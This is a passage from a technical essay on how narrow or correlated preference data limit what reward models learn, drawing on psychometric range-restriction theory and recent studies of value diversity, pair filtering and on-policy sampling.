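A narrow range makes the weights less precise. For a single feature with weight w, let d be the difference in that feature between responses A and B. The model's probability that an annotator chooses A is p = σ(wd). If y is 1 when the annotator chose A and 0 otherwise, the derivative of the pair's log-likelihood with respect to w is (y − p)d, and the second derivative is −p(1 − p)d². The second derivative measures how sharply the likelihood peaks around the best weight, and its magnitude, p(1 − p)d², is the Fisher information that the pair provides about w.

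The information from separate pairs adds up. In large samples, the variance of the estimate is the inverse of the total, which *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) notes is the smallest variance an unbiased estimator can have. The standard error is therefore

SE(w) = 1 / √(Σ p(1 − p)d²)

If the weight is small, p is close to 0.5 and p(1 − p) is close to 0.25. If the two responses appear in random order, the mean of d is zero and the mean of d² is the variance of d. With 10,000 pairs and feature differences with a standard deviation of 1, the sum is 10,000 × 0.25 × 1 = 2,500, and the standard error is 1/50, or 0.02. If the standard deviation of the differences is only 0.1, the sum is 25 and the standard error is 0.2. The developer would need a million pairs to bring the standard error back to 0.02.

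An error of this size matters once the policy writes responses that differ more than those in the training data. Suppose annotators don't care about the feature, but each model's estimated weight is one standard error too high. For two responses that differ by 3 units, the model trained on the wide sample predicts that 51.5 percent of annotators would choose the one with more of the feature, while the model trained on the narrow sample predicts 65 percent.

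Ge and colleagues' bound connects this to the SD ratio. The additional loss in the target population, compared with a model that has the true weights, is proportional to

Tr(I(T) × I(S)⁻¹) / n

where I(T) and I(S) are the average information per pair in the target population and in the training sample, n is the number of pairs, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With one feature and a small weight, this is simply U²/n. If the feature differences vary half as much in training as in use, the additional loss is four times as large as it would be with equally many pairs from the target population. With several uncorrelated features, the values of U² add up, so one feature with an SD ratio of 0.1 contributes as much as 100 features with no restriction.

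A corrected correlation loses precision at a similar rate. In an example from Dunbar and Linn with 100 cases and a population correlation of 0.50, the standard error rises from 0.075 without selection to 0.198 when test scores vary three times as much among applicants as in the selected sample. A reward model has this extra error as soon as the developer uses it on responses that vary more than those in its training data, even though nobody has applied a correction formula as psychometricians do.

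Inattentive annotators add to the problem. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) assumes that an annotator's attention, β, multiplies the effect of the reward difference on their choice. Each label then provides β² × p(1 − p) of information about that difference, so halving attention quarters the information. Larger feature differences help only up to a point, since p(1 − p) approaches zero as the choice becomes obvious.

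Moderate restriction of a single feature is a minor problem at the scale at which developers work. With 100,000 pairs and an SD ratio of 0.67, the standard error of its weight is below 0.01. The loss of precision is serious for features that hardly vary, and datasets differ greatly in which features these are. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) estimates that the trait of using more bold and italic text is relevant in 60 percent of pairs from general "arena" data, in which users compare chatbots, 31 percent of those from MultiPref, and only 2 percent of those from PRISM, a dataset focused on value-laden topics. If the two responses differ by one unit of this trait in these pairs and not at all in the rest, 10,000 pairs give a standard error of 0.026 at the arena rate and 0.14 at the PRISM rate.

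### Features that never vary

If no pair in the dataset differs on a feature, every weight for that feature fits the data equally well. Training still produces a weight, but it comes from the starting point, the pretrained language model, or a penalty on large weights, not from the annotators. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. A weight near zero can mean that annotators are indifferent to the feature or that they never saw a pair that differed on it.

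A reward model can learn a feature's weight only if the feature differs between the two responses in some pairs. A dataset may contain thousands of formal and informal responses, but if annotators compare formal responses only with formal ones and informal only with informal ones, the model can't learn whether they prefer formality. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give a general condition for the case in which each response has its own reward and the model uses no features. The comparisons must connect every response to every other, either directly or through other responses. Otherwise, the difference in reward between the separate groups could be anything.

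For rewards that are a weighted sum of k features, they prove a bound on the error. Let e be the vector of errors in the weights, and let Σ be the average over all pairs of ddᵀ, where d is now the vector of feature differences. For any positive λ, with probability at least 1 − δ,

√(eᵀ(Σ + λI)e) ≤ C × √((k + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²)

C is a constant, B is an assumed upper limit on the length of the weight vector, and γ shrinks as more extreme rewards become possible. With a single feature and a negligible λ, the left side is the size of the error times the standard deviation of the feature differences. Reducing this standard deviation to a tenth therefore raises the limit on the error tenfold, as in the standard error calculation.

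If a feature never varies, Σ contributes nothing and the left side is √λ times the error. The inequality then can't bound the error much below B, which was already assumed, and more pairs of the same kind don't help. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) finds a similar dependence in choices between lotteries. The smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix, which corresponds to the combination of features that the data cover worst, governs how fast the estimates improve. When this eigenvalue was zero, reaching the same accuracy took more questions.

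A weight that the data don't determine is harmless if its feature also doesn't vary when the reward model is used. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The data determine only the second weight, but that is enough to choose between the two responses. The first weight matters once a policy can change the first feature. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses in which a policy that picks the response with the highest estimated reward falls short of the best response by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. A policy that lowers its reward estimates for poorly covered responses gets arbitrarily close to the best response as the number of comparisons grows.

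### Features that vary together

The weights on two features can be uncertain even when each feature varies a lot, if annotators rarely have to choose between them. For example, if truthful responses nearly always follow the instructions better too, the data show that people like the combination but not how much each feature contributes.

Suppose the differences on two features both have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at ρ. With small weights, the variance of each estimated weight is then

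1 / (0.25 × n) × 1 / (1 − ρ²)

The second factor is the variance inflation, which is 1 for uncorrelated features and about 5.3 for ρ = 0.9. In the example with 10,000 pairs, this raises the standard error of each weight from 0.02 to 0.046. The errors in the two weights correlate at −ρ, so when one weight is too high, the other is usually too low. The sum of the weights therefore remains precise, with a standard error of 0.021, while the standard error of their difference is 0.089.

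A reward model can therefore do well on new pairs from the same source, where the better response is usually better on both features and the sum determines which response scores higher. It does worse when one response is more truthful and the other follows the instructions more closely.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses scored from 0 to 5 for qualities such as truthfulness and instruction-following. Instead of using human choices, they calculated each response's reward as one quarter of its truthfulness score plus three quarters of its instruction-following score. They marked the response with the higher reward as preferred and broke ties at random. They then drew four training sets of 15,000 pairs, in which the differences on the two scores correlated at 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9.

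The reward models received embeddings (numerical representations of a text) from the language model Llama-3-8B, not the scores, and only a small network on top of the embeddings was trainable. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained three models per correlation and kept the version of each that did best on 2,000 validation pairs with the same correlation. One test set matched the training data. The other contained only trade-off pairs, in which each response was better on one of the scores, so its correlation was −0.8.

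| Correlation in training | Expected share of trade-off pairs | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The expected shares come from the formula for normally distributed differences, 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell by 1.7 points on similar pairs and 6.7 points on reversed pairs. Since guessing gives 50 percent, the models lost almost half of their advantage over guessing on reversed pairs. Truthfulness and instruction-following correlate at 0.63 across UltraFeedback, which suggests that a developer who uses the dataset as it is would be near the third row.

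Part of the gap between the two test sets is unrelated to training, since even the models trained on uncorrelated scores did 4.8 points worse on reversed pairs. This is presumably because responses with opposite strengths are usually closer in overall reward. The matched test sets also contain fewer of these difficult pairs as the correlation rises, so the nearly constant accuracy on the matched sets may hide some deterioration. The decline within the last column is the clearest evidence of deterioration.

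The network had to find the two qualities among the many properties of a text that an embedding records. When the two almost always occur together, a blend of them predicts the labels nearly as well as the right combination, and validation on similar pairs doesn't reveal the difference. Variance inflation for two known features can't explain a decline this large, because at ρ = 0.9 the standard errors would be 2.3 times as large and 15,000 pairs would still determine two weights quite well.

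Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment is mainly about correlated features. They changed the correlation between the scores but did not set out to reduce the variance of either one. The labels also followed a formula, so they contained no human error or disagreement. A direct test of range restriction would reduce the variance of the scores while holding their correlation constant.

### The overlap assumption

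Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use the experiment to illustrate an assumption from causal inference. Predicting what annotators would choose in a new situation requires data on comparable situations, unless one makes assumptions about the shape of their preferences. In its simplest form, the requirement is that every combination of a prompt and two responses must have some chance of appearing in the dataset. They call this positivity, or overlap if it must also hold for every kind of annotator.

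For literal texts the assumption is hopeless, since nearly every possible response is missing from any dataset. They therefore apply it to features. If a limited set of features captures everything about a text that influences its reward, it is enough that every combination of these features can occur:

0 < P(features of the prompt, features of A, features of B) < 1

Even this condition is hard to meet. Language models tend to answer work-related questions formally, so the data may contain almost no informal answers to them. Complete answers usually need some elaboration, so few are also succinct. When a combination is rare but possible, overlap holds and enough data would separate the features, but that may take far more data than the developer has. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar place their UltraFeedback results in this category. In another experiment, they strengthened the correlation between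 prompt type and the annotator's objective until some combinations never occurred.

Range restriction can violate overlap in the same way. If a dataset contains no response above 300 words, the probability of a 900-word response is zero. If long responses are very rare, the assumption technically holds but gives little protection. Overlap is a sufficient condition but not a necessary one. A Bradley–Terry model that treats the effect of length as linear can learn the weight from responses of 100 to 300 words and apply it at 900 words, as long as the effect really is linear.

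### Curved relationships

Length is unlikely to have such an effect, because people dislike both very short and very long answers. Suppose the true reward for a response of L words is

r(L) = −((L − 500) / 200)²

The reward peaks at 500 words. It is −4 at 100 words, −2.25 at 200 and −1 at 300. A line through the values at 100 and 300 words rises by 1.5 for every hundred words. At 900 words, the line predicts +8, while the true reward is −4.

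Bradley–Terry models determine only differences between rewards, so it is more informative to compare the 900-word response with a 300-word one. The line predicts that the 900-word response is 9 points better, so almost every annotator would choose it. It is actually 3 points worse, and about 5 percent of annotators would choose it.

This error is almost invisible within the range of the data. The line deviates from the curve by at most 0.25 and ranks any two lengths in the same order, so both would have the same accuracy in a test on responses of 100 to 300 words. The curvature shows only in the strength of preferences. The line predicts that 82 percent of annotators prefer 200 words to 100, and that the same share prefer 300 to 200. The true shares are 85 and 78 percent. A developer who checked for this difference could detect it with a few hundred pairs of each kind.

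The slope also now varies from sample to sample. A sample of responses between 400 and 600 words would give a weight of about zero, and one of responses between 700 and 900 words would give −1.5 per hundred words. Ge and colleagues prove that in some cases of this kind, maximum likelihood converges to the wrong weights for the target population, even with unlimited data. Dunbar and Linn report simulations that show the same weakness in the psychometric formulas. When only the top tenth of cases remained, a correction for selection on a third variable was nearly exact for linear relationships but clearly too low for those that flattened at the extremes.

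A more flexible model doesn't make up for missing data, even though a neural network can learn curves and Ge and colleagues argue that large models make correct specification more realistic. Suppose a developer adds a squared term to the model, which is exactly right in this example, and collects 10,000 pairs with lengths spread evenly between 100 and 300 words. The estimated difference in score between responses of 900 and 300 words has a standard error of about 2.8, and the true difference is −3. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 would take about 300,000 pairs. Estimates from a network that could also learn other shapes would be even less certain, although the network would still output a single score.

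The best length also depends on the task. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of summaries and creative writing, which have different ideal levels of conciseness. A slope learned from one task can therefore have the wrong sign for the other.

### Selection on labels and omitted features

Selecting data based on the outcome can change a slope, but the change can be quite different in the Bradley–Terry model than in linear regression.

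Suppose three annotators independently judge each pair, and the developer keeps only unanimous verdicts. If each annotator prefers A with probability p, the odds of a unanimous verdict for A rather than B are p³ to (1 − p)³. The log-odds are three times those for a single annotator, so every weight triples. A pair in which 60 percent of annotators prefer A appears to have 77 percent support for A. The regression line becomes steeper, whereas Dunbar and Linn's became flatter after selection on the outcome. The ranking of responses doesn't change, because all the weights grow by the same factor, but the model overstates how much people agree.

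Selection on a feature that the model can't detect does change the ranking. Suppose responses vary independently in truthfulness and clarity, both with a standard deviation of 1, and annotators value each at 0.3 per unit. The developer keeps only the half of the responses with the highest sum of the two. Among these, a response that is one unit more truthful is on average 0.47 units less clear, because unclear responses were kept only if they were truthful enough to compensate. The qualified pilots with poor coordination had compensating strengths for the same reason. If the reward model can't detect clarity, its weight on truthfulness falls to about 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.47, or 0.16. A model that detects both features would recover both weights.

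Errors in judging truthfulness have a similar effect, since a reward model has to infer truthfulness from the text. If its estimates have a reliability of 0.80, a small weight comes out at about 80 percent of its true value. Suppose the candidate responses vary only half as much in actual truthfulness, while the errors stay as large as before. The variance of true differences falls to a quarter, reliability drops to 0.50, and the model recovers only about half of the weight. Hunter and colleagues expected lower slopes after indirect selection for this reason. The same mechanism means that slope invariance rarely holds exactly for the features people care about.

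Some of the lost weight can go to features that annotators ignore. Suppose annotators ignore length, but it correlates at 0.60 with true quality. If the model measures quality with a reliability of 0.80, length receives about a fifth as much weight per standard deviation as measured quality. Length helps predict the labels because it carries information about true quality that the model's imperfect measure misses.

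In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) describe two ways a reward model comes to rely on spurious features. Either chosen and rejected responses differ on the spurious feature on average, or the spurious feature correlates with features that do matter, which they call leakage. Both are properties of the distribution the pairs come from, and they conclude that adding more pairs from the same distribution does not remove the reliance.

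In a correctly specified model, the weight on an irrelevant feature converges to zero unless that feature is perfectly correlated with the relevant ones. This is compatible with the previous result if the model misses something about the preferences, such as a nonlinear relationship, an omitted feature or an error in the measured features. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) shows that, in a simulated decision problem with five reward features, more comparisons reduced the sampling error in the estimated reward but did not remove the error from inaccurate features.

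### Regularization

Developers often add a penalty on large weights to keep a model from fitting noise. A common penalty is λw²/2, and with a single feature it multiplies the estimated weight by approximately

information / (information + λ)

With 10,000 pairs, a small weight and feature differences with a standard deviation of 1, the information is 2,500, and a penalty of λ = 100 leaves 96 percent of the weight. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the information is 25 and the same penalty leaves only 20 percent. The penalty makes the estimate systematically too small, whereas an unpenalized estimate would have been imprecise but right on average.

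The penalty also determines how the model divides credit between correlated features. If two features always rise and fall together, the data determine only their combined effect. The penalty is smallest when the model relies mostly on the feature that varies more, because a smaller weight on that feature produces the same difference in reward. If one feature varies twice as much as the other, it receives 80 percent of the credit. Suppose candidate responses differ greatly in length but only slightly in accuracy, and the longer response is always the more accurate one. The model will then mainly reward length, even if annotators care only about accuracy. If the correlation is imperfect, the effect of a fixed penalty shrinks as the number of pairs grows.

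Leaving out the penalty doesn't necessarily solve this. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to the feature difference, so a model that starts with all weights at zero arrives at the same 80 percent. In a language model, the relevant variation is in the numbers that make up the hidden representation. A quality that matters a lot to people may correspond to a small numerical difference, and the developer can't simply scale it up as a statistician would scale up a spreadsheet column.

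The model's design also affects the result. Razin and colleagues compared the usual reward model with an "implicit" one, which calculates the reward from how much more probable a response is under the trained model than under a reference model. They trained both kinds on UltraFeedback with the same loss, starting from the same six language models. The implicit models usually ranked paraphrased or translated responses less accurately, because they relied more on specific words. They did as well or better on mathematics and code.

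## Candidate responses that are too much alike

A reward model learns only from the differences between the responses in a pair, and most developers sample these responses independently. If the responses to a prompt vary on a feature with standard deviation s, and two responses in the same candidate set correlate at ρ on that feature, the variance of the feature difference is

2s² × (1 − ρ)

Independent sampling makes ρ zero. The spread of the differences then depends only on s, which is small if the model nearly always answers the same way.

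Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. Suppose a model writes a religious answer 4 percent of the time. The probability that four independent samples include at least one religious answer is then 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15 percent. Fewer than 8 percent of pairs contrast a religious answer with a secular one, and the other pairs contain no information about this preference.

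Raising the sampling temperature varies the wording of the responses more than the values they express. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. A temperature of T raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/T. If a secular opening is 49 times as likely as a religious one at a temperature of 1, a temperature of 1.5 reduces the odds to about 13 to 1. The same change applies to every other word in the response, and most of these words have nothing to do with religion. As the temperature rises, the text eventually becomes incoherent, while religious answers remain uncommon. Zhang and colleagues tried several temperatures between 0 and 1 and found no consistent relationship between temperature and the range of values in the responses.

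### Similarity within and between models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar responses are when a prompt has no single right answer. They sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts from real users, then compared the responses' embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones. In 79 percent of cases, one model's responses to a prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. For random pairs of responses from the whole pool, the average was between 0.1 and 0.2. Even at a temperature of 2, with a sampling method designed to keep high-temperature text coherent, 61 percent of pairs had a similarity above 0.8.

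Using several models added less variety than one might expect. The average similarity between responses from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a metaphor about time, most responses compared time to a river.

The similarity scores are hard to interpret, however, because two answers to the same prompt share a topic and format even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed responses from 43 of the original models. Pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but it is much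 smaller than the comparison with unrelated prompts suggests. Human writers might also repeat themselves (people have compared time to a river since antiquity), but nobody has collected a matching set of human answers.

For preference data, the content of the responses is more informative than their similarity scores. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time and had a language model label what each response compared time to. Among the 617 responses that used a single metaphor, 85 percent compared time to a river. Two of these responses drawn at random would both be about rivers 72 percent of the time. An annotator comparing two river responses could still say which is better written, but not whether a river is a better image than, for example, a thief. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so this example is close to the worst case among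 them.

A high similarity score doesn't show which features vary too little, because two nearly identical texts can differ in one decisive fact and two differently worded texts can express the same values. Similarity scores therefore can't be used to calculate an SD ratio. Zhang and colleagues came closer to such a ratio by measuring values in both people's choices and models' responses.

### The values people chose and the values models expressed

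Zhang and colleagues used two dimensions that Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first contrasts secular-rational values, such as reason and openness to social change, with traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority. The second contrasts self-expression values, which include individual autonomy and tolerance, with survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security.

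The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips, writing help or a summary of who the Normans were. For each prompt they selected three responses by hand, two representing opposite ends of a value dimension and one that was balanced. A fourth response was the default answer from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. About 70 percent of the response sets varied on one of the two dimensions above, and the rest concerned gender roles or individualism.

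The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples were nationally representative on characteristics such as age, gender, education and region. Each participant saw 20 random prompts and picked a favorite from the four responses. The researchers coded a choice as 1 if the response was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0.5 if it was balanced, and 0 if it was traditional or survival-oriented. A person's score on each dimension is the average of their coded choices, excluding any choice of the default Llama response.

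The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, which answered freely. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged each answer by comparing it with the balanced response that the participants had seen. On the hand-labeled responses, GPT-4o was right 80 to 91 percent of the time, depending on language and dimension. The answers received the same codes of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers averaged these over all prompts, with 20 repetitions per model.

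People's scores centered on "balanced" in all five countries, with many people on each side of both dimensions. Most of the variation was within countries. In English, nearly all the models' scores were secular-rational and self-expressive. This pattern was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted toward traditional and survival values.

Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English responses matched only 41 percent of human preference scores. To calculate this, they took the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The figure therefore describes people's average positions, not the share of individual choices that a model would have satisfied. It also counts people as matched if they are more secular than every model.

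Excluding the default response makes the gap look larger. Participants chose the default 61 percent of the time in the United States, 53 percent in Italy, 51 in France, 45 in Brazil and 35 in India. Picking at random would give 25 percent. The researchers excluded these choices because the default usually expressed the same values as one of the curated responses, which gave those values two options out of four. With the default included, people's scores move toward self-expression, though many in every country still fall on the survival side. Many people apparently liked the usual style of answer, whether for its values or for other reasons.

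The exclusion also leaves few choices per person. If the two dimensions had equal shares of the prompts, a participant saw about seven response sets for each dimension, and the average American made only about three usable choices on each. If someone picked among the three curated responses at random, their average would have a standard deviation of 0.24. The models' scores are averages over all the prompts, so chance affects them much less. This difference in averaging explains part of why people's scores are widely scattered and the models' are tightly clustered, but not why the models cluster in one corner while people's scores center on the middle.

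### Asking one model for different responses

The models' default answers rarely covered the other values. Averaged across models, 15 percent of sets of four independent responses included a traditional response, and 30 percent included a survival-oriented one. Zhang and colleagues then asked each model to write all four responses at once and told it that the responses should "represent diverse values". This raised the shares to 60 and 53 percent, although the instruction did not mention any of the values in the test.

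They call the method negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of response in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. In the formula at the start of this section, ρ becomes negative and the differences grow. The models probably also wrote more traditional responses overall, which increases s, because spreading out the same number of traditional responses would have had little effect. If every independent response had a 4 percent chance of being traditional, making sure that no set of four contained more than one would raise their coverage only from 15 to 16 percent. Compared with what the policy normally writes, the resulting data show range enhancement.

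To test whether this helps a model learn preferences, Zhang and colleagues built three datasets from the prompts in PRISM, with 5,463 prompts for training and 608 for testing. In the first dataset, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote four independent responses per prompt at a temperature of 1. The second used PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models at the same temperature. In the third, Llama wrote four deliberately different responses. A GPT-4o judge marked the response in each set that best expressed a given value. When several tied, the researchers chose one arbitrarily, so sets of similar responses produced partly random labels.

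They tried four ways of steering a model toward each value:

- Prompt steering puts ten examples of preferred responses into the model's instructions.
- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the preferred responses.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning. Here the reward came from the judge, which compared the policy's new responses with those in the dataset.

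The same judge then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. A win rate of 50 percent means training had no effect on the value in question. The table gives the win rates after DPO for Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

| Target value | One model, independent samples | 21 models, independent samples | One model, deliberately different |
|---|---|---|---|
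| Secular-rational | 53% / 51% | 53% / 52% | 70% / 64% |
| Traditional | 49% / 50% | 56% / 53% | 81% / 82% |
| Self-expression | 68% / 59% | 63% / 62% | 96% / 87% |
| Survival | 51% / 58% | 62% / 60% | 81% / 85% |

For the three methods that change the model's parameters, Zhang and colleagues describe a jump from near chance to around 70 to 90 percent. Two thirds of the 24 results with deliberately different responses fall in that range, and all fall between 55 and 96 percent. Steering toward secular-rational values worked least well, perhaps because the original models already expressed them. When prompt steering is included, the third dataset beat the responses from 21 models in 31 of 32 comparisons. The exception was prompt steering of the smaller model toward survival values, where the win rate was 43 percent.

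The DPO results are easier to interpret than the GRPO results because the penalty for moving away from the original model varied across the GRPO runs. The researchers adjusted this penalty to keep GRPO from collapsing into refusals or other useless answers. It was often weaker for the third dataset, so some policies trained on that dataset could move further from the original model.

None of the four methods tests a reward model alone. DPO has an implicit reward, but GRPO used the judge directly instead of learning a reward from the pairs. The labels came from a single judge with one fixed goal, whereas people weigh values against accuracy, clarity and other qualities. On 120 hand-labeled pairs, this judge was right 86 percent of the time on the first dimension and 78 percent on the second. Its errors matter less here because the experiment tested whether a model could learn the judge's preferences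 from each dataset, and the same judge defined success.

The failure of ordinary sampling is strong evidence that similar candidates are a problem, because even a consistent judge could not convey a simple preference through responses that rarely differed on it. The success of the new method is narrower, since the instruction asked for diverse values and the test measured values. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown a benefit for other kinds of preference. Schaeffer and colleagues' results are a reason for caution. When they asked models for unusual metaphors, the embeddings became much more varied, and the most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance.

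Zhang and colleagues used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the first turn of each conversation, three of the four responses are deliberately different and the fourth is a default Llama answer, so the data also include the kind of response that a policy would normally produce.

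### Keeping only pairs with a large gap

Developers can also enhance the range after sampling by discarding pairs in which the responses are too similar. The direct way is to filter out pairs with a small difference in reward.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, trained a reward model on all their data and used it to calculate the gap between the two rewards in each pair. They then trained a new reward model on only the pairs with the largest gaps. The data came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of about 160,000 comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness.

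Their theoretical argument starts from the fact that most pairs have only one label. If 60 percent of annotators would prefer response A, the ideal training loss would give A a weight of 0.6, but a single label gives it a weight of 1. For a pair with reward gap g and probability p that annotators prefer the better response, the squared error in the loss is

(1 − p)² × g²

The formula doesn't justify removing the closest pairs in particular. Lin and colleagues conclude that pairs with a high and consistent p are best because the first factor is small for them, but the second factor grows with the gap. If p follows the Bradley–Terry model, the error is zero for a pair with no gap, peaks at a gap of about 1.3 and then falls.

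The evidence on label noise is more convincing. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs 12 times each. For the 20 percent of pairs with the largest gaps, it gave the same verdict every time on more than half of the pairs, and 83 percent of its verdicts agreed with the original human labels. For the 20 percent with the smallest gaps, it gave the same verdict every time on fewer than 40 percent of the pairs, and less than half of its verdicts agreed with the human labels. A reward model trained only on the pairs with the smallest gaps did worse than guessing.

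They then used the new reward models to train three policies and also tested the filter with DPO. GPT-4 compared the policies' answers with the preferred responses in the test set. The table shows the best result for each kind of data.

| Policy | All data | Random subset | Largest gaps | Share of pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
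| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |
| Llama 2 7B with DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 60% |

With 512 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points. Picking the best of several subset sizes also makes the filtered results look somewhat better than they are. Still, filtering improved on the full dataset by 5 to 11 points in all four cases, which is hard to attribute to chance.

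The reward models improved less clearly. Their accuracy on test pairs stayed about the same, but their "calibrated accuracy", the average probability a model assigns to the response the annotator preferred, rose. If a model gets the same number of pairs right but assigns higher probabilities to the preferred responses, it has mainly become more confident. This may still help reinforcement learning, which depends on the size of reward differences, but it doesn't show that the model has learned more about what people want.

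The gap between two responses may be small because they are nearly the same, in which case the pair contains little information, or because each is better on a different feature and their advantages cancel out. Suppose annotators value truthfulness and clarity equally, and the differences on the two are independent and normally distributed. In half of all pairs, one response is more truthful and the other is clearer. If the developer keeps only the half with the largest gaps, these trade-offs make up just a quarter of the remaining data. The standard deviation of each feature difference rises by about 20 percent, but the two differences now correlate at 0.30. Filtering widens the range of each feature but removes many of the pairs that would help distinguish the effects of the two features. A correlation of this size lowered accuracy on trade-off pairs in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment.

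Lin and colleagues found that performance fell when they kept less than about half of the data, and they suspect that the reward model had learned a "relatively simplified preference". They did not report accuracy separately for close pairs, where such a simplification would be easiest to see.

Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses. The scores of six leading reward models correlated less with the average rating when the responses were similar in quality or when annotators disagreed about them. The researchers suggest this is because the models were trained on clearly different responses. However, selecting responses of similar quality also restricts the range of ratings, which alone lowers correlations. A correlation of 0.50 would fall to about 0.37 if the selection reduced the standard deviation of the human ratings by 30 percent. The finding is therefore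 only weak evidence that filtering is harmful.

### Sampling from the current policy

Many developers collect new comparisons of the policy's responses as it improves. A good policy seldom makes gross errors, so a reward model trained only on obvious contrasts may not be able to rank the policy's responses. On-policy pairs contain the finer distinctions that remain, and their range of quality matches that of the policy's current output.

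Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, give a mathematical account of the advantage. They define a target policy, which is the best trade-off between high reward and staying close to the starting policy. The coverage constant C measures how well a sampling policy covers this target. It is the smallest number for which

V(target) ≤ C × V(sampling)

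holds for every combination of features, where V is the variance among responses to the same prompt. With a single feature, C is the square of the inverse SD ratio, U². With several, the combination that the sampling policy covers worst determines C.

Kim and colleagues compare a learner that samples only from the starting policy with one that repeatedly samples from its latest policy, collects labels and trains with DPO. To bring the error in the policy's parameters down to ε, they need roughly these numbers of pairs:

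Offline: C / ε²

On-policy: the larger of R² / ε² and C × log(R/ε)

R limits how far the target can be from the starting policy, C is the worst case within that distance, and both expressions leave out constants and smaller factors. Poor coverage makes every pair less informative for the offline learner, however many it collects. It affects the on-policy learner mainly at the beginning, because each batch moves the policy closer to the target and the next batch then covers the target better. In experiments with language models, on-policy DPO also outperformed the offline version and improved steadily from round to round.

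This guarantee holds only if each batch is large enough, and the required size grows with C. Below that size, the first update may not improve coverage, and later updates may not either. Earlier theoretical work that Kim and colleagues cite found that, in the worst case, any learner starting from a poor policy needs roughly C samples, whether it works online or offline.

On-policy sampling therefore also has trouble with features that the policy almost never varies. Suppose the target policy should give religious answers half the time. If the current policy gives them 4 percent of the time, the ratio of the target policy's variance to the current policy's is 0.25 / 0.0384, or about 6.5. If it gives them once in a thousand responses, the ratio is about 250. In Zhang and colleagues' first dataset, Llama-3.3-70B generated its own training responses, which made the data nearly on-policy for that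 model. After DPO, its win rate for traditional values was 50 percent. They ran only one round, so this doesn't contradict the theory, but it shows that a policy may learn little from its own typical answers.

On-policy data also become narrower as the policy's responses grow more alike in style. The resulting reward model may be accurate on this policy's responses but inaccurate on those of another policy, or of the same policy after further training has changed its style. Kim and colleagues' proofs concern a fixed target policy and assume that the feature list is known, that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and that the target policy varies on every feature. The proofs give little indication of how a reward model would score responses far from that target.

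Kim and colleagues also propose a compromise in which half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed set of prompts and responses, chosen in advance to make the least certain prediction as precise as possible. In theory, two rounds are then enough, and the number of pairs no longer depends on C. A well-chosen offline set can therefore supply the coverage that the starting policy lacks, so offline data are not inherently inferior.

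To choose such a set, developers would need a list of the relevant features and a way to produce responses with any combination of them, and they have neither for ordinary text. Asking a model for diverse values is a rough substitute that leaves most of the choice to the model. Editing one feature of a response at a time would give developers more control.

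## Prompts drawn from a narrow set

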